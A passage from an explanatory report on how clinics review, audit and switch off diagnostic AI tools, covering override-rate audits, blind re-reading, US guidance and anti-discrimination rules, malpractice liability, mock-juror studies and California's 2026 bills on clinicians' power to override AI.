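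Other remedies are still proposals. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors might weigh contrary evidence more seriously if the software were labeled experimental. Another proposal, from the lung trial, is to direct review to the cases where the model is least confident. All 15 of the model's wrong predictions were among the 242 cases with the lowest confidence, but the pathologists didn't see the confidence figures, so nobody knows whether seeing them would have helped catch more errors.

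Guo and colleagues propose saving work by dropping the usual second pathologist's review when the model confidently predicts cancer. In a separate group of 250 biopsies, 172 would have qualified, and all were cancers. Of about 225 frozen sections (tissue that a pathologist examines during surgery) that would have qualified, two were benign. No one skipped a review in that study. Regular sessions without the software are also a plausible way to preserve skill. The colonoscopy results give clinics a reason to try them, but the colonoscopy study did not test whether they work.

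## How a clinic organises review

Doctors seldom discover from experience that a program is wrong, so a clinic has to organise review so that it finds errors. The clinic needs to know which tools are in use, how often each is wrong for the clinic's own patients, and what reviewers did with the outputs. Nobody can reconstruct most of these facts afterwards, so the clinic has to start this work before it buys any tool.

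### Before the software reaches a patient

The clinic begins by listing every tool whose output can affect a diagnosis. Purchase orders alone would give an incomplete list, because an update to the record system can add a sepsis score that nobody decided to buy, and doctors may be consulting chatbots that the clinic never chose. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals and found that, among those using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had tools from the vendor of their record system and 50% had built some of their own. For each tool, the list should give the version, the intended use, the intended patients, the inputs, the staff who see its output and a person responsible for it.

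Before buying an AI tool, the clinic questions the vendor. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission (a leading US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends asking how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the clinic's patients. For example, the guidance notes that a tool developed on mostly young, healthy people may perform poorly for older ones. It also recommends settling during contract talks who will monitor the tool, and keeping a channel open for the vendor to announce changes.

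The clinic then tests the tool on its own past cases and compares the outputs with the best diagnosis available. A few hundred consecutive cases show how many false alarms to expect, but they include too few patients with a rare disease to show how often the tool misses it. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, 300 consecutive chest X-rays will include about three, and a poor tool could flag all three by luck. The clinic also needs X-rays from patients known to have had the condition. If the tool flags 94 out of 100 of these, its true sensitivity probably lies between 88% and 97%, which is precise enough to detect a tool that performs much worse than the vendor claimed.

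A clinic can check whether live data reach the software correctly by running the tool silently, so that it analyses current patients but nobody treating them sees the output. Tests on past cases can't show this. Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, published a procedure in 2022 that includes a silent stage. Staff register every algorithm that supports clinical decisions, and each one passes through development, silent evaluation, a limited trial in care and general use. An oversight committee decides at each step whether the algorithm may continue. Silent running delays any benefit to patients, so a clinic has reason to keep it short when a tool already has strong trial evidence.

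### Reviewers, time and escalation

For each tool, the clinic decides which role is responsible for reviewing the output and who covers nights and leave. The reviewer should be able to make the diagnosis without the software, because people rarely correct an error they would have made themselves. An emergency doctor may be qualified to check a flag for a broken wrist but not a suggested type of lung cancer. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the software and access to evidence it lacked, such as an earlier scan or an examination of the patient.

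The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend training specific to each role and tool, with access to the tool's documentation. Cases from the local test can serve as training material. If the clinic shows reviewers a mix of the tool's right and wrong outputs and asks them to diagnose the cases, the reviewers learn what the tool's errors look like, and the clinic gets a rough estimate of how often they catch them. The estimate will probably be too high, because people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested.

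A clinic has to schedule enough review time for the number of cases it expects. Suppose it finds in a pilot that careful review takes three minutes per output. A radiologist with four hours for review can then check 80 outputs. If the tool produces 130, the radiologist has to spend less than two minutes on each or leave 50 for someone else. A clinic that counts on the software to save time should do this calculation before launch, because the software may save time only if reviewers hurry.

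Some cases need a second clinician, and reviewers should know in advance which ones. A reasonable rule would send a case on when:

- the reviewer and the software disagree about a condition that could seriously harm the patient within hours;
- the software gives no output, or warns that an input is missing;
- the patient differs from the people on whom the vendor and the clinic tested the tool;
- the reviewer can't reach a diagnosis without relying on the software's answer.

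The second clinician should form an opinion before seeing the AI output, or their agreement will mean little. That clinician also has to be reachable. If escalating a case means waking a senior colleague, reviewers will be tempted to settle it themselves, so the clinic should count escalations by time of day.

### What the record should hold

A signature shows that a named person accepted responsibility for a report, but not how long they spent on it or whether they opened the scan. It also doesn't record what the software displayed, so an auditor can't tell whether the doctor agreed with a good suggestion, accepted a bad one or never saw a suggestion at all.

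Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. TAFP's *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, an article for the state's family doctors, relays a medical liability insurer's advice to keep audit trails and fully document any role AI played in a clinical decision.

A more useful record would let someone reconstruct the review. For the woman with chest pain whose operation date a clerk had mistyped, it might look like this:

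| What to record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and version | Diagnosis list, version 4.2 | Find other patients if this version proves faulty |
| Inputs | Breathlessness, chest pain, operation two weeks ago | Distinguish bad data from bad analysis |
| Output as displayed | Pulmonary embolism, first of five | See what the reviewer was responding to |
| Reviewer's first diagnosis | Rib fracture, entered at 14:02 | See what the output changed |
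| Time the output appeared | 14:05 | Confirm the order of events and measure review time |
| Decision | Override at 14:11 | Count overrides |
| Reason | Operation was three years ago; X-ray shows a fracture; blood test makes a clot unlikely | Correct the date and look for similar errors |
| Later outcome | No clot found within 30 days | Judge whether the override was right |

The software can fill in most of the review record. It should save the output as displayed, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time, and an updated program may give the same scan a different score. The doctor only has to enter a first diagnosis, a decision and a reason.

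Many systems require a reason only when the doctor overrides the AI, which makes agreeing quicker. A clinic can reduce that pressure to agree by having doctors pick a reason from a short list, with one click, whether they agree ("visible on the scan" or "fits the examination") or override ("wrong input" or "examination contradicts it"). Doctors will sometimes click carelessly, and each click takes time. For a tool with thousands of routine outputs a week, the clinic might ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases.

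### Comparing overrides with known errors

The simplest audit compares how often reviewers override a tool with how often it is wrong. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, they have corrected errors in at most 1% of outputs. The share of the tool's errors that they catch is therefore at most the override rate divided by the tool's error rate.

Suppose a hospital has one tool that names the likely cause of a rash and another that labels wrist X-rays as showing a fracture or no fracture. Over three months, reviewers check 2,000 outputs for each tool and override 20 (1%) for each.

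| | Rash tool | Wrist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the local test | 8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong outputs to expect in 2,000 | 160 | 16 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Most errors the reviewers can have caught | 20 | 16 |
| Fewest errors they can have missed | 140 | 0 |
| Highest possible catch rate | 12.5% | 100% |

With a 1% override rate, reviewers of the rash tool accepted about 140 wrong answers even if every override was right. The hospital can work this out without reopening any cases. For the wrist tool, the same rate could mean that reviewers caught all 16 errors and wrongly overrode four correct outputs, or that they caught none and were wrong in all 20 overrides. To find out how many errors they caught, the hospital has to check those 20 cases. If later X-rays confirm 12 of the overrides, the reviewers caught about three-quarters of the errors. If they confirm only two, the catch rate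 is about 12.5%, no better than the highest possible rate for the rash tool.

The comparison is reliable only if the tool's error rate is accurate. If the wrist tool's 0.8% came from four errors in 500 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. In that case, reviewers who overrode 1% of its results would have missed at least half the errors. The rate can also change when the vendor updates the software or the hospital buys a new scanner.

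A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the pathologists disagreed with the AI's prediction in 371 readings, about three times as often as the AI was wrong, but they were right in only 26 of them. A manager who tells reviewers to override more because their override rate is low could easily produce the same result.

For a tool that raises flags, the clinic should calculate the override rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases, because a combined rate would hide problems in either group. In the earlier example of pneumothorax triage, 911 of 1,005 flags were false alarms, so radiologists who rejected only 1% of flags would accept about 900 false alarms. The software was wrong about only six of the 8,995 patients it did not flag, so if radiologists overrode 1% of those results, nearly all of the roughly 90 overrides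 would be mistaken.

### Re-reading cases and checking times

To find wrong AI outputs that reviewers accepted, which override counts can't show, a second clinician re-reads a random sample of the cases where the output was accepted. The second clinician reads "blind", with the original evidence but without the AI output or the first reviewer's decision, because two readers who see the same AI prediction may both accept its error. When the two clinicians disagree, a third opinion or a later test result should decide who was right. Otherwise, the audit will count the second reader's mistakes as the first's.

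At least 140 of the rash tool's 1,980 accepted outputs were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about seven errors, enough to confirm the problem and see what the errors have in common. Random sampling works less well for the wrist tool. If reviewers missed four of its errors, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about four times in five, and finding none would rule out only error rates above about 3%. For rare errors, the clinic will find more by looking at patients who came back with the same complaint or whose later tests contradicted the first diagnosis. These cases can't give a reliable error rate, because many misdiagnosed patients never return to the clinic, but they show what kinds of errors reviewers miss.

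Having a second clinician re-read a case works better for images than for consultations. A second radiologist can look at the same wrist X-ray as the first, but a second doctor who has only the visit note and a photograph of a rash can't ask the patient about a new medicine that the first doctor didn't ask about.

The auditor can use review times to choose cases to re-read. Each kind of case needs its own baseline, since radiologists in the PRAIM study read scans that the software had tagged as normal about twice as fast as scans with no tag or alert. The clinic can time reviews during the pilot, when reviewers are taking care, and then look at cases that they later accepted much faster. If a doctor signs ten notes within one minute, the auditor should ask why. But the log records only how long a screen was open, and a doctor may have studied the scan elsewhere first or left the output open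 during lunch.

Easy cases take less time, so a fast review isn't necessarily careless. The clinic can test whether fast reviews contain more errors by re-reading equal numbers of fast and slow reviews of similar cases. If they don't, the clinic has little reason to slow reviewers down.

Reviewers shouldn't be the only people to audit their own work. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends a division of labour borrowed from finance, in which front-line staff use the tools, a risk team monitors performance and bias, and internal auditors verify the results. A small practice can't staff this, but it could swap samples of reviewed cases with a neighbouring practice. Whoever does the audit should avoid turning its measures into targets, because reviewers can meet a set override rate by overriding the AI at random, or a 30-second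 minimum by leaving the screen open.

### Switching a tool off

Before a clinic starts using a tool, it should decide what would make it stop, who can order the stop at any hour, and how staff will work without the tool. Good reasons to stop include a vendor update that the clinic hasn't tested, an error that recurs in similar patients, and audit results that are clearly worse than those from the local test.

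Switching the software off can also harm patients. Without triage software, for example, a patient with a collapsed lung may wait longer. If the fault affects only one scanner or one group of patients, a partial stop may do less harm than a complete one. Staff also need to be able to work unaided, which is another reason to hold regular sessions without the software.

After a clinic stops using an AI tool, it has to find the patients already affected. If version 4.2 of the diagnosis list had been misreading dates since March, a clinic that recorded the version and the doctor's response in each case could find every patient whose doctor saw that version's output. Reviewers could start with the patients whose doctor accepted it. A clinic that had kept only signatures would have to reopen every chart since March.

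The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend treating AI failures as patient safety events. Staff would enter them in the hospital's incident system and tell the vendor. Where appropriate, the hospital would also report them through the FDA's channels if the tool is a regulated device, and send an anonymised account to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports. Sharing reports matters most for rare errors, because a fault that affects one patient in 5,000 might look like an isolated mistake at any one hospital, while reports from fifty hospitals could reveal a pattern.

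### How many hospitals test and monitor their tools

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report some testing, but many don't test everything. Chang and colleagues give these figures for 2024:

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% |

In 2023, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% tested them for bias. Both shares have since risen. In 2024, between 15% and 21% of respondents answered "don't know" to each question, which is a poor sign because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

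Healthcare Dive reports lower figures from a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. These are close to the 2023 figures for testing all or most models, so the gap between the studies may largely reflect what each counted as testing. In both studies, richer or larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to test locally. Patients at small independent hospitals may therefore have less protection from a tool that doesn't suit them, although independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems).

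The federal figures probably overstate how well hospitals oversee diagnostic tools. Hospitals reported on themselves, only 51% responded in 2024, and the survey counted software for billing and scheduling as well as for clinical risk. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. This could mean that oversight is thorough, or that each body assumes another is doing the work. The figures also describe checks on software, so a hospital could report testing every model without having measured whether its reviewers catch errors.

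### How binding the guidance is

No US hospital has to follow the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias assessment and training. It recommends that a named person with technical expertise lead the work, that the hospital's board receive regular updates, and that staff check tools more often the closer those tools are to decisions about care. It sets no measure for override rates, review times or blind re-reading, so a hospital could follow it completely and still not know how often its reviewers catch AI errors.

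In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. CHAI had published more detailed playbooks shortly before. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight elements, which include managing a tool over its whole life and overseeing outside vendors.

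The certificate covers the organisation and its governance. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the programme doesn't evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for monitoring its tools, but a patient can't infer from this that any particular tool is accurate or that the doctor reviewing its output has enough time.

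The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, set out its policy on AI in June 2024 (reprinted in Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita, 2024, in *Annals On Call*). The college holds that AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them. It recommends testing with real users in varied clinical settings, a mechanism for feedback, and training at every level of medical education. The AMA has published a guide to governing AI in health systems, which TAFP recommends to its members. Neither the college nor the AMA can compel a clinic to follow its advice.

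State medical boards license and discipline doctors. In 2024, their national federation adopted a policy under which physicians remain responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed its advice as well as why they departed from it. The policy is only a recommendation to the boards, but a board could apply the same standard when it investigates a complaint. A doctor who had recorded reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for overriding it would be better prepared to answer the complaint.

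England's National Health Service (NHS) treats its clinical safety standard DCB0160 as mandatory for organisations that deploy health IT systems. Under the version issued in 2018, each organisation must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and make a written case that the system is safe enough to use. The standard covers health software in general, and each organisation decides whether to log the risk that reviewers agree too easily with an AI, and how to measure it.

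### The US rule against discriminatory tools

American clinics do have one binding federal duty to examine the tools they use. It comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and so covers most hospitals. The regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* and CustomsMobile (2024) reproduce:

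- A clinic must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule covers more than AI. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition includes any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, so a paper scoring sheet counts. The definition doesn't cover tools for scheduling, staffing or medical coding.

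A clinic could search its list of tools for these inputs and find, for example, a heart-risk program that uses the patient's age. It could then split its local test results by age group. If the program detected 92% of cases in younger patients and 78% in older ones, the clinic might lower the threshold for older patients and accept more false alarms, or have a doctor assess them without the score. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hasn't prescribed particular measures. According to the National Law Review, whether a clinic's efforts were reasonable depends partly on whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, such as questioning the developer, reading the medical literature or analysing complaints.

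Checking inputs won't find every discriminatory tool. A tool with no information about race can still work less well for one racial group, for example because the training data included few people from that group. Only a test that compares results between groups is likely to expose this. The general prohibition still applies to such a tool, but the specific duties to identify and mitigate don't. The rule also gives no protection against a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

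Complying with nondiscrimination law is about to become harder because the requirement for model cards is ending. Before the final HTI-5 rule, the California Attorney General warned that providers would lose a critical tool for meeting their duties under that law without these cards. Hospitals will have to ask vendors which inputs an AI tool uses and how well it works for different groups.

The regulation, section 92.210, remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that contains it, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In its 2 June notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and states that the rest of the rule still applies.

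Enforcement is less certain. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a policy brief from October, covers a new HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use "disparate impact", meaning harm to a group whether or not anyone intended it, to establish discrimination under that law. Section 92.210 rests on a different statute, but that statute takes some of its grounds and enforcement methods from Title VI. Few clinics or vendors set out to build a tool that works worse for one race, so the practical effect of section 92.210 on racial discrimination may depend largely on whether HHS still acts against unintended harm.

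## The power to override and who answers for errors

A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed a 2026 California bill in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, arguing that health professionals who use AI "retain full oversight and responsibility". But a reviewer can have responsibility without oversight if they sign for an AI output they had no practical way to reject.

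### When a reviewer can really override

A reviewer has a real power to override an AI output when:

- they may depart from it on their own judgement;
- they have the time and information to decide whether they should;
- their employer doesn't punish them for doing so.

Even when doctors are protected from punishment for overriding the AI, a hospital can discipline a doctor for a careless override, as long as it treats careless agreement the same way. If it investigates only overrides, its doctors will soon learn that agreeing with the AI is safer for them.

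Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to start the sepsis protocol, which includes antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid, whenever the software sounds an alert. The alert sounds for a man with heart failure. His nurse thinks his fast pulse and breathlessness come from his heart, in which case the fluid could harm him. The instruction doesn't let her withhold the fluid, the screen shows a score with no reasons, and her manager counts every alert she doesn't act on within an hour as a failure. She has no real power to override the software, although a doctor could in theory cancel the treatment later.

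The hospital has a good reason for its rule, since sepsis can kill within hours and a patient may die if a nurse dismisses a correct alert. But the hospital could let her take the blood samples, hold off on giving the fluid and call a doctor, who would have to come within ten minutes. She could then act on her doubts without being the only person to judge them.

A radiologist paid per scan usually has full permission to reject the software's findings, but she loses money when checking them properly takes extra time. Say she reads 12 scans an hour at $40 each, and the software marks a lung nodule that she suspects is an old scar. She can accept the mark with one sentence recommending a follow-up scan. To reject it, she has to find the patient's earlier scans and compare them, which takes five minutes and costs her the $40 she would have earned by reading another scan. If this happens ten times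 a day, she loses $400. The clinic could fix this by paying for the comparison or by paying her by the hour.

Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage overrides. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could be negligent. One said responsibility for a prescription is "still 100% on me". Another worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect their liability. Clinics need override records for their audits, but those records can also become evidence against the doctor.

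### Four cases in negligence law

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. When AI is involved, the breach is usually the hardest part to judge. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that US and German law used to define the standard of care largely by customary practice. Both now use a more flexible standard, based on what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances with the knowledge and resources available.

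This standard applies to what the clinician did at the time, so the clinician isn't negligent merely because the AI turned out to be right and they were wrong.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | The diagnosis is right, so there is normally no claim about it | The patient may be harmed. Would a competent clinician have rejected this output? |
| **AI wrong** | The patient may be harmed. Would a competent clinician have noticed the error? | The clinician avoids the AI's error, but may be liable for a careless error of their own |

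When a doctor rejects a correct output, the patient's lawyer can use that output to show that the doctor was warned. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a dilemma in thyroid imaging in which a clinician could be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis. But a warning is weaker evidence when it comes from a tool that is often wrong. In the earlier example of pneumothorax triage, about 9% of flags were right, so a competent radiologist would reject most of them. A patient whose flag was one of the 9% would still have to prove that the radiologist read the X-ray carelessly and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference.

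A doctor who follows a wrong output cannot fully defend the decision by saying that the software suggested it. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether they rely on AI or not. A doctor who accepted a clot as the diagnosis without asking about an obviously doubtful operation date would have a weak defence. But if most competent doctors would also have accepted the output, the doctor may have met the standard of care even though the patient was harmed. The patient would then have to claim against the clinic or the vendor, or go without compensation.

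The law is less clear when the AI recommends something other than standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen that negligence law favours established practice, so a doctor takes a greater legal risk by following an AI's unusual, personalised recommendation. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues instead that following the AI looks like the safer way for a doctor to limit liability.

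Courts have had few chances to decide the question. Tacconelli and colleagues ran an experiment partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, cases are hard to find because parties settle most malpractice claims out of court and out of the public record, and the rest can take years.

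### Claims against the clinician, the clinic and the vendor

A claim against a clinician depends mainly on expert evidence about good practice. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a jury usually decides between them. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinion often decides the case.

A clinic may have to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a tool it never tested on its own patients, giving reviewers too little time or ignoring repeated reports of the same error. In two studies described by the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when a harmful event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. The effect was smaller when the physician seemed to work actively with the AI instead of just relying on it.

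A patient who sues the vendor would usually claim that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. One wrong output doesn't prove a defect, because a tool whose vendor says it detects 94% of cases will miss six of every hundred when it performs as described. *Explainability matters* notes that defects and causation can be so difficult to prove that patients sue the practitioner or hospital even when the software was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and in some cases lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

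Vendors of general language models can also point to their disclaimers. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* reports limited precedent for holding the organisations behind these models liable, partly because many models come with disclaimers or advise the user to consult a professional. That advice offers little protection when the user is already a medical professional. *Explainability matters* predicts that more of the liability will move to manufacturers as software takes over more decisions. For instance, the vendor of an autonomous retinopathy screening system can't blame a reviewing clinician for an error, because the software made the decision.

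When several parties are at fault, the amount a patient can collect depends partly on the state's rules for dividing damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the main US rules. Suppose a jury values a patient's injury at $2 million and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the doctor 30%, but the vendor is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient collects $600,000 from the doctor or the doctor's insurer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from the doctor. This protects the patient better, but it makes the doctor pay for the vendor's mistake. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, such as 50%.

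Doctors disagree about who should be responsible for AI errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, has warned ministers that doctors and the NHS could face negligence claims over such errors.

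### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

With so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality that led to the patient's death. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. For the brain bleed, the results were:

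| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of the extra blame in the last row is reasonable, because a radiologist who was correctly warned has more reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often such warnings are false. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI is always right, and he reports that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes errors. A clinic that has measured its tool's error rate on its own patients therefore has useful evidence for a trial, if the judge admits it.

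In March 2026 the same group reported a way to reduce the penalty. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presents a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that the radiologist had looked once before seeing the result and once after.

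Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The gap is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). Penn State describes jurors as "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is about 41%. The 53% after two readings is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI.

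The study can't show whether jurors favoured the radiologist for forming an independent opinion or simply for looking twice. As AJMC (2026) points out, it also leaves open whether a second reading would help the radiologist's defence when the AI misses the abnormality too. Still, the study gives doctors a legal reason to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, in addition to the modest evidence that doing so helps them catch errors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that two readings may take longer than one. A radiologist paid by the scan could therefore earn less by reading twice for legal protection.

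Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". He says patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. If most of a tool's flags are false alarms, as in the pneumothorax example, radiologists who were afraid to reject any of them would order many unnecessary tests.

Participants in Bernstein's experiments knew whether the AI had been right. An older experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), gave 2,000 US adults a case in which harm followed whatever the doctor decided. A doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system before treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants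 rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with the US public and added the German public and German physicians.

The average ratings are easiest to compare when sorted by the dose the patient received:

| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
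|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the US public, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice was rated about as well as one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose, contrary to what Price and colleagues feared. The AI's agreement raised ratings most, by 0.76 points, when German physicians judged a nonstandard dose. This matters because physicians serve as the court's experts in Germany.

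These differences are modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find the doctor's decision reasonable even when it departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. The experiment used a single cancer case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Participants in these studies also didn't hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, as a real jury would. But each experiment found that doctors can face harsher judgement for rejecting AI advice, and none found a general penalty for following it.

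### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. A radiologist who has to check 130 outputs in the time needed for 80 is in this position, because she signs every report even though the clinic knows she can't examine them all properly.

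In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise laws that add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for, such as correcting errors or taking responsibility for them. A reviewer needs time, skill and information to correct errors, but any licensed clinician can be held responsible without having them.

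Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to divide fault in harmful events involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked participants to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the person using the AI or to the victim, rather than all of it moving to the company that deployed the AI. The researchers didn't test a diagnosis, but in that setting the user would be the clinician and the victim would be the patient.

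There is a good argument for keeping a named clinician responsible. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and who can be reported to a licensing board or sued. The software can't fill that role, and most patients have never heard of the vendor. Clinicians who know they will have to answer for a diagnosis also have more reason to check it.

This is a strong argument for making clinicians explain and defend their decisions, but a weaker one for holding them liable for errors they had no fair chance to catch. Some of these errors, including most of those in the lung pathology trial, occur in cases that the clinician would also have misdiagnosed alone. Blaming the clinician for such an error would do little to prevent another. Negligence law should already protect a clinician who did what a competent colleague would have done. But that protection depends on jurors understanding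 how difficult the case was and how often the AI is wrong, and on the court hearing about the clinician's working conditions.

### California's two bills on clinical judgement

In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills on this problem. AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would have protected workers who overrode AI and limited the arguments that vendors and hospitals could use against them. AB 1979, by Assemblymember Bonta, required clinics to preserve professional judgement. The California Nurses Association (2026) supported both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September and signed AB 1979.

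AB 2575 became narrower as it went through the legislature. An early version described by the California Legislature would have banned employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgement. The April version, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), required clinics to give information to anyone using clinical decision support software or viewing its outputs. That information included a notice that workers providing direct patient care could override an output if they judged this appropriate for the patient, or necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The digest of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), does not mention the notice.

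The final version declared it state policy that workers providing direct care should be free to use their professional judgement. It prohibited employers from retaliating against them and let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It also dealt with superseding cause, a defence in which a defendant argues that someone else's later act broke the link between the defendant's mistake and the injury.

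Suppose faulty software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse gives it. The vendor could argue that the nurse's failure to override the software was the superseding cause, and that the vendor therefore owes nothing. AB 2575 would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, including hospitals. According to the digest, it would have barred only arguments that would end the defendant's liability completely, so a jury could presumably still have found the nurse partly at fault.

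According to an analysis for the California Assembly, existing state law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a vendor can still try to blame the nurse for not stopping the system.

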